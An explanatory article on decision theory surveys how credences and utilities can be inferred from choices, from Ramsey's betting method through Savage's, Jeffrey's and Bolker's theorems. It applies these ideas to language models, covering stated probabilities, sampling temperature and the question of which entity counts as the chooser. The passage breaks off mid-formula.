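# Inferring Credences and Utilities from the Choices of AI Systems

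## What it means to infer credences and utilities from choices

Inferring credences and utilities from choices means working out what an agent believes and wants from what it does. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome. An observer can't see either one directly and can only record behavior, such as the option an agent takes, the bets it turns down, and the sentences it accepts as true. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a rich enough set of choices would determine both, and Richard Jeffrey and Donald Davidson later developed the idea in different directions. All three had human agents in mind, but researchers now apply versions of the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether those systems have beliefs at all is still in dispute.

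### A refused bet

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give an example that illustrates most of the difficulty. A model says an event is 60% likely, then rejects a bet that would win it two points if the event happened and lose it one point if not. The two answers seem inconsistent, but there are several possible explanations. The model may be less confident than it said. It may be averse to risk, so that the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain. It may be averse to betting on any terms. Or it may have no stable credence in the event, and each answer may depend on how the question was worded.

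The apparent clash comes from the standard theory of rational choice. An agent's preference ordering ranks options by which it would choose over others, with ties allowed. According to the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the average of the option's possible utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will result. Suppose that each point is worth one unit of utility and that refusing is worth 0. With a credence of 0.6, the bet has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8, which is above 0, so the model should accept. More generally, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when p × r − (1 − p) is above 0, or equivalently when the credence p is above 1/(r + 1). At 2:1 the threshold is one third, well below 0.6.

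All of this depends on the assumption about points. With different point values or a lower credence, the refusal can be sensible. In each row below, refusing is worth 0.

| Interpretation | Credence | Utility of winning | Utility of losing | Expected utility of betting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and points at face value | 0.60 | 2 | −1 | 0.80 | Accept |
| Less confident than stated | 0.25 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 | Refuse |
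| A loss counts four times as much | 0.60 | 2 | −4 | −0.40 | Refuse |
| Betting itself costs one unit | 0.60 | 1 | −2 | −0.20 | Refuse |

The last three rows describe different agents, and the single refusal fits all of them, which is why belief and desire have to be inferred together. If winning is better than refusing by G, and losing is worse than refusing by L, the agent accepts when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. A refusal therefore shows only that p/(1 − p) is no larger than L/G. For example, a credence of 0.6 makes p/(1 − p) equal to 1.5, so it is compatible with the refusal as long as losing matters at least 1.5 times as much as winning. Improving the odds until the model accepts doesn't help much, because the tipping point gives one equation with two unknowns, and a higher credence can still offset a greater dislike of losing.

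An observer who already knew an agent's credences could work out its utilities from its choices, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first case with a traveler who ranks three holidays from worst to best as Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, the observer can offer a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff and adjust the chances until the traveler is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That makes it 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both scales are valid because utility, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has no natural zero or unit.

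Here the observer knew the chances and inferred the utilities. To compare credences, the observer can instead hold the prize fixed. Someone who would rather stake the same prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely, provided the prize is worth the same to them however the coin lands. An observer who starts with neither known chances nor known utilities faces a circular problem, because each is needed to infer the other. Ramsey used a special kind of bet as a starting point.

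### Representation theorems

Mathematicians and philosophers have proved representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then there are credences and utilities for which its choices always maximize expected utility. In the best-known version, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, the preferences determine exactly one set of credences, and they determine the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. An observer who knew the agent's complete preference ranking could in principle work out both.

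Some of the conditions look mild. Preferences must be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, so that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C also ranks A at least as high as C. A more demanding condition is that if two options lead to the same outcome in some circumstance, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is. People regularly break this rule. In a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second requires the reverse.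 No utilities can satisfy both requirements, so the theorem does not apply to these people, at least while the options are described in this way.

The theorem also needs far more data than anyone collects. Savage's agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including options no one could ever choose, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. An observer of a real agent sees a few dozen or a few thousand choices, and many combinations of credences and utilities may fit them.

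### From a good description to a belief

If some credences and utilities fit an agent's choices, it is a further question whether the agent has them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two ways of understanding a credence. On a mentalist reading, a credence is a real psychological state that, together with utilities, causes behavior. On a behaviorist reading, common in microeconomics, it is a formal construct that the theorist derives from preferences.

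Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that can be suitably interpreted as rational in light of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes this position to Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Smolin and Wilder quote a sharper formulation that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave in 2025, on which a system has a given set of beliefs and desires exactly when an observer can predict its behavior "sufficiently well" by assuming that it has them and is rational.

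Under this definition, an interpreter tests assumptions about rationality, beliefs and desires together, and so may explain the refused bet by adjusting any of them. The test is how well the combination predicts behavior. An interpreter could always reconcile the refusal with the 60% by inventing a distaste for that one bet, but this wouldn't help predict the next one. A general aversion to losses would have to show up in other choices, such as bets on coin tosses. Smolin and Wilder note a related danger in their own statistical work. If the rules for turning a belief into actions are flexible enough, a single number could in principle encode any behavior, so the rules need restrictions before a good fit means much. The definition also gives no cutoff for "sufficiently well", which leaves room for borderline cases.

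Interpretationism sets no specific requirements for what is inside the system, and many philosophers think it should. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a personal detail that the model brings up later. An interpretationist might credit the model with a belief on that basis. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for an internal state that carries the information and plays the right part in producing the later reply.

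### How a language model produces a choice

A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". These probabilities depend on the input text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network.

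To produce text, software uses the probabilities to pick one token at random, adds it to the input, and runs the network again. Keeling and Street give the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?", which may first yield "David" and then, once "David" has been added, "Fincher". Because the selection is random, the same prompt (the text that a user or researcher supplies) can lead to different answers on different runs. A model's choices are therefore often stochastic, so the observer has a probability that the model will pick each option instead of the single choice that a classical theorist would have.

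That probability depends partly on a setting called temperature, which the user can often change. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the token probabilities, and a high one flattens them. Suppose a model offered a bet gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" a probability of 0.3 at the standard temperature of 1. With the same weights and prompt, the model accepts about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, about 60% at 2, and almost always at temperatures close to 0. Reading the acceptance rate directly as a strength of preference would therefore be a mistake, and reading it as a credence in the event would be a worse one.

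Developers make these systems in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make it better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France. It might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training data. If the prompt is written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the same model will tend to supply the assistant's answer. In the second stage, developers use example conversations and human rankings of responses to make the assistant's manner more dependable. Training therefore complicates any inference from choices. A model may turn down a bet because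 examples of cautious replies shaped its weights, and it is not obvious whether an interpreter should treat the refusal as evidence of a utility, a habit of speech or something else.

Inferring credences and utilities from choices also requires deciding which entity made the choices. One set of weights serves many conversations at once, and what a user types in one has no effect on another unless the system carries text across. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the hardware doesn't identify the chooser either, since successive steps of a single conversation may run on servers in different states, while one chip may process many conversations in parallel. They distinguish the model (the architecture and its weights) from the virtual instance (the model as it runs in one conversation). A researcher who asks for a probability in one conversation and offers the corresponding bet in a new one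 is observing two instances of the same model. To treat both responses as evidence about one credence, the researcher has to assume that the credence belongs to the weights, or at least that both prompts elicit the same credence.

### The kinds of evidence

Rankings of outcomes are the closest to the classical data. A researcher describes two outcomes, asks which the model prefers, and repeats the question over many pairs. The answers are mainly evidence about utility, and without risk, a strict ranking gives only the order of the outcomes. For example, suppose four outcomes have utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of 2 or 4 has an expected utility of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for an even chance of 0 or 5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the second gamble's expected utility to 5, which reverses the comparison.

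Keeling and Street describe several ways to infer a model's credence in a claim, such as that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. One can ask the model how confident it is and take its stated probability, say "75%", as its credence. One can ask a hundred times who directed the film and count how often the model answers Fincher. Or one can present the claim, ask whether it is true or false, and look up the token probability of "True". These three methods can give different results, and each depends on a different assumption about how the model puts its beliefs into words.

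Bets and decisions again depend on utilities as well as credences. The researcher can state the payoffs, as in the refused bet, or can describe a practical problem, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease, in which the harms of a missed case and a false alarm take the place of the odds. Stated payoffs fix the utilities in advance only if the model values the points as the prompt specifies, and a language model has no evident use for points. Smolin and Wilder, among others, have tested how well the probabilities a model states predict such decisions.

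Sequences of actions provide the most information per case but are the hardest to interpret. Someone who walks past the nearest café to a more distant one may prefer the coffee there or may believe that the nearer one is closed. If they try the nearer door first and then walk on, they probably didn't start out believing it was closed. Each step narrows the combinations of beliefs and goals that could have produced the whole path, assuming the agent plans reasonably well. A poor planner with the same beliefs and goals could have taken a different route.

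## Ramsey's method of measuring belief with bets

Ramsey described his method in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 and which was published in 1931, after his death. He wanted to show that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief. First he had to explain what it means to believe something to degree 0.75 rather than 0.5, and he thought degrees of belief had no precise meaning until someone specified how to measure them.

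### Why not feelings or money

Ramsey held that a firm belief differs from a weak one in how far a person would act on it. He thought it plainly false that stronger beliefs come with stronger feelings of conviction, which a person could notice by introspection, because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with almost no feeling. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, quotes his remark that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". Someone walking across a bridge is very confident that it will hold, but probably feels nothing about it. Even when people say they just know how strongly they believe something, Ramsey took them to be judging what they would do in hypothetical circumstances.

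The established way to measure belief was to offer bets for money. Under that method, someone who will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.6 in rain. Ramsey called the method "fundamentally sound" but thought it too narrow and too inexact. An extra dollar may matter less to a person who already has many, some people like or dislike betting for its own sake, and being offered a bet may change a person's opinion.

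The diminishing value of extra money can cause a large error by itself. Suppose someone with no other money values any sum at its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 units of utility and $25 is worth 5. If their credence in rain is 0.5, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains has an expected utility of 5, and they will trade it for $25. An observer who treats dollars as utility would conclude that their credence is only 0.25.

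Ramsey solved this problem by measuring utilities first and then using them in place of dollars. He assumed that people choose the option with the greatest expected utility. He knew that this wasn't true of everyone all the time, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it is false. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, interprets the assumption as covering only careful choices between simple gambles, made by people who are neither distressed nor drunk. That makes it more plausible, but it also limits which behavior an observer can use as data.

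### Finding a credence of one half

Ramsey found a way to start without knowing either credences or utilities. He noticed that choices can reveal a credence of 1/2 whatever the utilities are.

Take an agent who would rather have $100 than nothing. The observer doesn't know how much more she values it, but offers her two gambles on a coin that someone will toss in another room. One pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays nothing on heads and $100 on tails. If she is indifferent between them, and h is her credence in heads, then

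h × u($100) + (1 − h) × u($0) = h × u($0) + (1 − h) × u($100).

This simplifies to (2h − 1) × (u($100) − u($0)) = 0. Since she prefers $100 to nothing, the second factor isn't zero, so h must be 1/2 no matter how strong her preference is.

The argument only works if she doesn't care how the coin lands. If her brother has bet his savings on heads, for example, she prefers "$100 and heads" to "$100 and tails", and the equation has four utilities instead of two. Ramsey therefore required the gambles to depend on a proposition whose truth makes no difference to how much the agent values any outcome. He called such a proposition "ethically neutral", though the term has nothing to do with morality.

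### Building the utility scale

With a neutral proposition of credence 1/2, such as a coin landing heads, the observer can compare differences in utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Every outcome has the same weight, so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), and therefore u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, present this as Ramsey's definition of equal differences in utility.

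The observer can now make a scale by repeatedly finding midpoints. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, both chosen arbitrarily. The observer then looks for a sum that the agent values exactly as much as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Coin gamble | Sum she values equally | Utility of that sum |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or $0 | $30 | 0.5 |
| $30 or $0 | $10 | 0.25 |
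| $100 or $30 | $58 | 0.75 |

These answers predict another of her choices, which the observer can check. The utility of $30 is halfway between those of $10 and $58, so she should be indifferent between $30 for certain and a coin gamble that pays $58 or $10. If she isn't, no utilities fit all her choices. The scale also extends beyond its starting points. If she values $100 as much as an even chance of $400 or nothing, then $400 has a utility of 2.

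### Measuring other credences

Once the observer has the utilities, a single indifference is enough to measure a credence. Suppose the agent is indifferent between X for certain and "A if p, B if not", where she prefers A to B. Then u(X) = c × u(A) + (1 − c) × u(B), where c is her credence in p, and so

c = (u(X) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)).

For example, let p be the proposition that it is raining in Oslo, and suppose she doesn't care whether it is. She is indifferent between $58 and a gamble that pays $100 if it is raining there and nothing if not. Her credence in rain is therefore (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75. An observer who used dollars instead of utilities would have calculated 0.58.

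At this stage p no longer has to be ethically neutral. In a footnote, Ramsey required only that A include the truth of p and that B include its falsity. Suppose the agent supports a football team, and the observer wants to measure her credence that it will win on Saturday. The observer uses coin gambles to assign a utility of 1.5 to "a win and $100" and a utility of −0.5 to "a defeat and no money." The agent is indifferent between a gamble that pays $100 only if the team wins and an outcome with a utility of 0.7, such as $52 and a canceled match. Her credence in a win is therefore (0.7 + 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.6. If the observer had ignored the agent's interest in the match and used utilities of 1 and 0 for the two prizes, the observer would have calculated a credence of 0.7.

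Ramsey measured conditional credence, the credence in p on the supposition that q, with a gamble that has three possible results. The observer compares "C if q, B if not" with "A if p and q, D if q but not p, B if not q". Both give B when q is false, so that case cancels out. If the agent is indifferent between them, her credence in p given q is (u(C) − u(D)) / (u(A) − u(D)). For example, an agent might assign utility 0 to receiving nothing, 0.5 to $30 and 1 to $100. If she is indifferent between getting $30 if it is raining in Oslo and getting $100 if it is raining and the trams there are late, her credence that the trams are late, given rain, is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Ramsey distinguished this from the credence she would have after learning that it was raining, because learning this might change her other beliefs too.

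He used these definitions to argue that credences obey the laws of probability. In the example, "$30 if it rains" has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The gamble on rain and late trams must have the same value, so her credence in both is 0.375, the product of 0.75 and 0.5. Her credence that it isn't raining must be 0.25, because "$100 if it rains, nothing if not" is the same gamble as "nothing if it doesn't rain, $100 if it does". He added that someone who broke these laws would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

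### What the theorem requires and what it fixes

Ramsey listed eight conditions on the agent's preferences. She must have a credence of 1/2 in at least one ethically neutral proposition, and if there are several such propositions, they must all lead to the same comparisons. Indifference and equality between utility differences must both be transitive. There must also be enough outcomes to fill in the utility scale. Between any two outcomes there must be one exactly halfway, and for any outcome and any difference in utility, there must be another outcome that differs from the first by that amount.

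Ramsey named the remaining two conditions but didn't explain them. One is continuity, and Elliott guesses Ramsey meant that for every gamble, there is a guaranteed outcome that the agent values equally. The other is an Archimedean condition, which rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Ramsey also assumed that the choice of prizes doesn't affect the measured credence. If a bet with prizes of $100 and nothing gives a credence of 0.75 that it will rain in Oslo, then a bet with prizes of $58 and $10 must also give 0.75.

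Because every pair of unequal outcomes has a midpoint, there must be infinitely many outcomes, and no observer could ask about them all. Ramsey sketched the theorem but didn't give a full proof, which he said would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". In Bradley's reconstruction, the conditions make differences in utility behave like differences between numbers, and the mathematician Otto Hölder's general theory of measurement then guarantees a numerical scale.

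Like Savage's theorem, Ramsey's method determines credences exactly and leaves only the zero and unit of utility arbitrary. For example, the observer could replace each utility u with 10 + 40u. Getting nothing would then have a utility of 10, $58 would have 40 and $100 would have 50. The credence in Oslo rain would still be (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.75, because changing the zero and unit doesn't affect the ratios of utility differences.

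This uniqueness assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and it doesn't settle whether the numbers describe anything real in her mind. Ramsey's essay interpreted them psychologically, but his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility.

### Savage's version

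Savage's 1954 theorem starts from credences rather than utilities. In his theory, states are complete descriptions of how the world might be, outcomes are the things the agent cares about, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to walking dry while carrying the umbrella in the states where it rains, and to carrying it in the sun in the others.

Savage compared an agent's credences in two events by asking which one she would rather stake the same prize on. To get numbers from these comparisons, he needed states that could be divided finely enough to measure her credences against. Suppose she thinks rain is more likely than drawing one of 74 chosen tickets from a fair lottery of 100, but less likely than drawing one of 76. Then her credence in rain is between 0.74 and 0.76, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow the range. Savage therefore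 needed infinitely many states, whereas Ramsey needed infinitely many outcomes.

Savage's theory also assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Bradley's counterexample is hot chocolate, which is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot day. Suppose an agent's credence in a cold day is 0.4, and a cup is worth 10 units to her on a cold day but 4 on a hot day. She will prefer "hot chocolate if the day is cold" to "hot chocolate if the day is hot", because 0.4 × 10 is greater than 0.6 × 4. Savage's test would then wrongly imply that she thinks a cold day is more likely. Ramsey avoided this problem by requiring neutrality only of the special propositions he starts with, and by later including the truth or falsity of p in the prizes.

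According to Bradley, Savage's conditions are much more plausible than Ramsey's as rules for a rational agent, and several of Ramsey's make sense only as requirements for measurement. Someone who wants to measure an agent's credences can still accept Ramsey's conditions for that purpose, but they are less help in arguing that a rational agent must have credences.

Ramsey's approach also appealed to experimenters. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (1956), Davidson and Suppes designed a related theory around experiments on people. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes tested a theory that measures utility and subjective probability separately in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*. Suppes published a version that works with any number of states, as long as the agent can choose a fifty-fifty mixture of two options. In *Role of Subjective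 Probability Utility in Decision Making*, he suspected that Savage's approach would be harder to apply in an experiment.

### Is any proposition ethically neutral?

Ramsey's method requires at least one ethically neutral proposition, and philosophers have doubted that there are any. His definition relied on logical atomism, the doctrine that every truth is built from simple facts that can vary independently. A simple proposition was neutral if the agent was indifferent between any two worlds that differed only in whether it was true. Jordan Howard Sobel objected that even the proposition that Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head isn't neutral, because he would care about it in worlds where he had bet money on it, though not otherwise. Elliott replies that this objection misapplies Ramsey's definition, because the two worlds have to be alike in everything else, including what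 each bet pays. The larger problem is that few philosophers now accept logical atomism.

Bradley calls a proposition P neutral if, for every Q compatible with both P and its negation, the agent values Q, "Q and P" and "Q and not P" equally. Elliott shows that even the result of a coin toss isn't neutral in this sense. Let Q be "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it doesn't and I get kicked in the shins". Given Q, heads means getting the money and tails means getting the kick, so the agent won't value them equally. We can construct a Q like this for any proposition that might be true or false, so nothing comes close to being neutral by this definition. Bradley thinks that good approximations are enough for such an idealized theory. That is reasonable if neutrality only has to hold for the outcomes in the gambles, but then the observer needs some way of knowing that it does.

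A related problem is that some of the gambles are impossible. Ramsey first described outcomes as complete possible worlds. In a complete world the coin has already landed, so if A is a world where it lands heads, "A if tails" is a contradiction. The test for a credence of 1/2 swaps the prizes, so it always produces at least one such gamble. Ramsey's answer was to use outcomes in the test that don't specify how the coin lands. Neutrality then has to guarantee that specifying how it lands wouldn't change an outcome's value.

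Elliott solves both problems by swapping equally good outcomes instead of identical ones. Suppose an agent likes heads for its own sake. She values "heads and $90" and "tails and $100" equally, and she values "heads and nothing" and "tails and $5" equally. The observer offers one gamble that pays $90 on heads and $5 on tails, and another that pays nothing on heads and $100 on tails. Let h be her credence in heads, x the utility of the better pair, and y the utility of the worse pair. If she is indifferent between the gambles, hx + (1 − h)y = hy + (1 − h)x, so her credence in heads is 1/2 even though she cares how the coin lands. Both gambles are possible because each outcome includes the coin result that produces it.

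From there Elliott proves that preferences determine credences exactly and utilities up to the choice of zero and unit, as Ramsey wanted. Instead of neutrality, his proof requires enough equally good outcomes that differ over some proposition of credence 1/2. This is plausible for most outcomes, since an unnoticed coin toss far away could usually have gone the other way without anyone caring. Elliott admits that some outcomes may be exceptions, and suggests that a weaker theorem could leave the affected credences unspecified or confined to a range. Unless further conditions are added, the theorem also allows credences that violate some laws of probability. Elliott counts this as an advantage, because ordinary people's credences probably violate some too.

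### Whether the offer changes the belief

Ramsey complained that offering a person a money bet might change their opinion, and Richard Jeffrey made the same complaint about Ramsey's own method. If a stranger suddenly offers you good odds on your train being on time, you may suspect that they know it will be late. Ramsey's gambles would change a person's opinions much more. To find out how an agent values entire courses of events, Ramsey imagined an observer who could convince her that the observer had "the power of the Almighty". To measure the football supporter's utilities, the observer would have to convince her that a coin toss could decide the match. If she came to believe that, she would also change her mind about many other things, including how likely the team was to win.

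Bradley replies that the agent doesn't have to believe the offers. The observer can ask what she would prefer if such gambles were reliable, and can tell her to leave her other beliefs as they are. This avoids deceiving her, but the method then depends on how well she can judge what she would prefer in situations she will never face. Bradley accepts this and points out that the method still differs from asking people to introspect their credences, which Ramsey had rejected. The agent reports only which option she would prefer, and the observer calculates the numbers. However, the method no longer applies to creatures, such as earthworms, that can choose but can't consider a hypothetical question.

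### Agents who do not maximize expected utility

The hypothetical version still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. In *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019), Neth considers an agent, Bob, who believes a coin is fair and values each cent equally. Bob is so averse to risk that he will pay only 10 cents for a gamble that pays a dollar on heads. An observer who already knows Bob's utilities and applies Ramsey's formula would infer that Bob's credence in heads is 0.1, when it is actually 0.5.

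If the observer derives Bob's utilities from coin gambles instead, the mistake shows up as a violation of Ramsey's conditions. Suppose that Bob always values a coin gamble at the lower prize plus a tenth of the difference between the prizes. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for a dollar, 10 cents then has a utility of 0.5, 1 cent has 0.25 and 19 cents has 0.75. He ought to be indifferent between 10 cents and a coin gamble that pays 19 cents or 1 cent, but he values that gamble at only 2.8 cents. An observer who makes this check will find the violation.

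Bob still passes the original test for a credence of 1/2, since he doesn't care which side of the coin wins him the dollar. Neth uses this to extend the method. The observer uses swaps like this to find events of known credence, measures the weight Bob gives each one in his choices, and then infers the credences of other events from their weights. This works as long as Bob follows a particular theory of risk, in which an event's weight depends only on its credence and rises with it.

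Real people depart from expected utility in less orderly ways. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete, most subjects preferred gamble A, which had a 10% chance of paying $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96, to gamble B, which had a 5% chance of paying $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. B gives at least as good a chance as A of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of paying at least $14 or at least $96. It would be strange to conclude from this preference that the subjects had no credences.

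Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, therefore returns to Savage's comparisons, in which the agent chooses which of two events will win it the better prize. Neth's theorem gives exact credences even for agents who make choices like these or who can't compare most of their options. It also covers an agent who distinguishes only good outcomes from bad ones, for whom Ramsey could never construct a fine utility scale. The prize must still be worth the same whichever event occurs, so the observer could again misread an agent who values hot chocolate more on cold days.

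## Jeffrey's theory of preferences among propositions

Jeffrey agreed with Ramsey that preferences reveal both beliefs and desires, but he wanted to use preferences people already have, without asking them to imagine that a coin toss could decide a football match. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he replaced gambles with propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". An agent can believe a proposition to some degree and also want it to be true. Jeffrey called the proposition's utility to the agent, if it is true, its desirability.

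Savage treated acts, states and outcomes as different kinds of thing, whereas Jeffrey treated them all as propositions, such as "I take an umbrella", "it rains" and "I get wet". The agent assigns each proposition a credence and a desirability, and an act is a proposition that she can make true. The observer's data are the agent's ranking of propositions by how much she would welcome the news that each is true, so the agent can prefer rain to sun even though she can't choose the weather.

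### The averaging rule

Consider a woman who is waiting for a reply to a job application. Her credence in each of four replies is 0.25. An offer at a high salary has a desirability of 2 for her, an offer at a low salary 0, a rejection that invites her to apply again −0.5, and a flat rejection −1.5. To find out how good it would be to learn only that she has an offer, Jeffrey used an averaging rule. If X and Y can't both be true, then

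des(X or Y) = [P(X)des(X) + P(Y)des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)],

where P is her credence. The desirability of an offer is therefore (0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.5 = 1, and the same calculation for a rejection gives −1. Dividing by the total credence turns the weights into conditional credences, so a proposition's desirability is the agent's expected utility on the supposition that it is true.

The proposition's desirability doesn't depend on how she divides it up. She could split "I get an offer" by office as well as by salary, and its desirability would still be 1. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that every reasonable theory of rational choice must have this property.

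The rule also gives the tautology "either I get an offer or I don't" a desirability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. She already knows the tautology, so learning it would be no news. If the observer always sets the tautology's desirability at 0, good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one.

Because the weights are conditional credences, Jeffrey's theory doesn't share Savage's requirement that the agent describe her decision in terms of states her acts can't influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. She would naturally consider how long she will live, but that depends on whether she quits, so in Savage's theory she would have to use something like how her body tends to react to smoke. In Jeffrey's theory she can use her credence that she will live to 80 given that she smokes, and her credence that she will live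 to 80 given that she quits.

### Averaging and impartiality

An observer who sees only the ranking can't start from the averaging rule, because that rule uses the credences and desirabilities the observer wants to find. The ranking has to meet conditions that make such numbers possible. It must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that a proposition's place in the ranking doesn't jump as the proposition gradually becomes broader or narrower. Two further conditions are distinctive of Jeffrey's theory.

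Averaging requires that if X and Y are incompatible and the agent prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between X and Y, "X or Y" ranks level with both. The applicant, for example, must rank "an offer" below a high-salary offer and above a low-salary one. Averaging is weaker than Savage's requirement that agents ignore outcomes two options share, and Allais's subjects don't directly violate averaging. It excludes propositions with a credence of 0, since if Y had a credence of 0, "X or Y" would be exactly as desirable as X. As Broome reports in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990), the mathematician Ethan Bolker left such propositions out of the set.

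Impartiality concerns how preferences reveal relative probability. Suppose that a high-salary offer could be for the firm's office in Leeds or the one in Bristol, and the applicant would be equally happy with either. To find out which she thinks more likely, the observer asks her to compare two pieces of news:

- a high-salary offer in Leeds or a low-salary offer;
- a high-salary offer in Bristol or a low-salary offer.

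Both pieces of news combine the same disappointing possibility with an equally good one, so her preference between them can depend only on how likely the good one is. If her credence is 0.10 in the Leeds offer and 0.15 in the Bristol offer, the desirability of the news that mentions Leeds is 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.57, and that of the news that mentions Bristol is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Her preference for the Bristol news shows that she thinks the Bristol offer is more likely. The observer can also find the ratio of her credences in the two offers. If the observer can divide the Leeds offer into two parts and the Bristol offer into three, and the test shows that all five parts are equally desirable and equally likely, the ratio is 2:3.

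The test is useful only if it gives the same answer with every third proposition, which impartiality guarantees. Suppose X and Y are incompatible and equally desirable. If "X or Z" and "Y or Z" are equally desirable for some Z that is incompatible with both X and Y and better or worse than they are, then the two disjunctions must be equally desirable for every such Z.

Jeffrey admitted that this condition has little appeal of its own, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome points out that its natural explanation, that X and Y are equally likely, already assumes that agents weight desirabilities by credences. Savage's assumption that the size of a prize doesn't affect which event an agent would rather bet on has the same weakness.

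### Bolker's theorem

Bolker worked out the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). He proved that if a ranking meets these conditions, and the set of propositions is complete and atomless, there are credences and desirabilities that obey the averaging rule and reproduce the ranking.

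A set of propositions is atomless if every proposition in it, apart from contradictions, divides into narrower ones that could still be true. For example, "I get an offer" divides according to whether a coin lands heads, and each half divides again with the next toss. In an atomless set, no proposition describes a whole possible world, so none can serve as one of Savage's final outcomes. Broome gives the example of a swim with friends, which may cause cramp, which may in turn lead to drowning. How much a person wants the swim, or anything else, depends on how likely they think its possible results are.

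*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses this feature to model agents who are still working out what they want. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and at first see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. When they consider "divide the orange" more closely, they find a version that is better for both than division had seemed, in which the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind.

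A set is complete if it contains the disjunction of any collection of its members, including infinite collections. If it contains "the letter arrives on day n" for every number n, it must also contain "the letter arrives on an even-numbered day". Rabinowicz explains in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that no countable set can be both complete and atomless. The theorem therefore requires more propositions than any language has sentences, which is a problem for Davidson's later plan to use sentences instead of propositions.

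### What the preferences leave open

Even a complete ranking of all these propositions doesn't determine the agent's credences. Bolker showed that if P and des fit the ranking, then so do

P′(X) = P(X) × [c des(X) + d]

des′(X) = [a des(X) + b] / [c des(X) + d]

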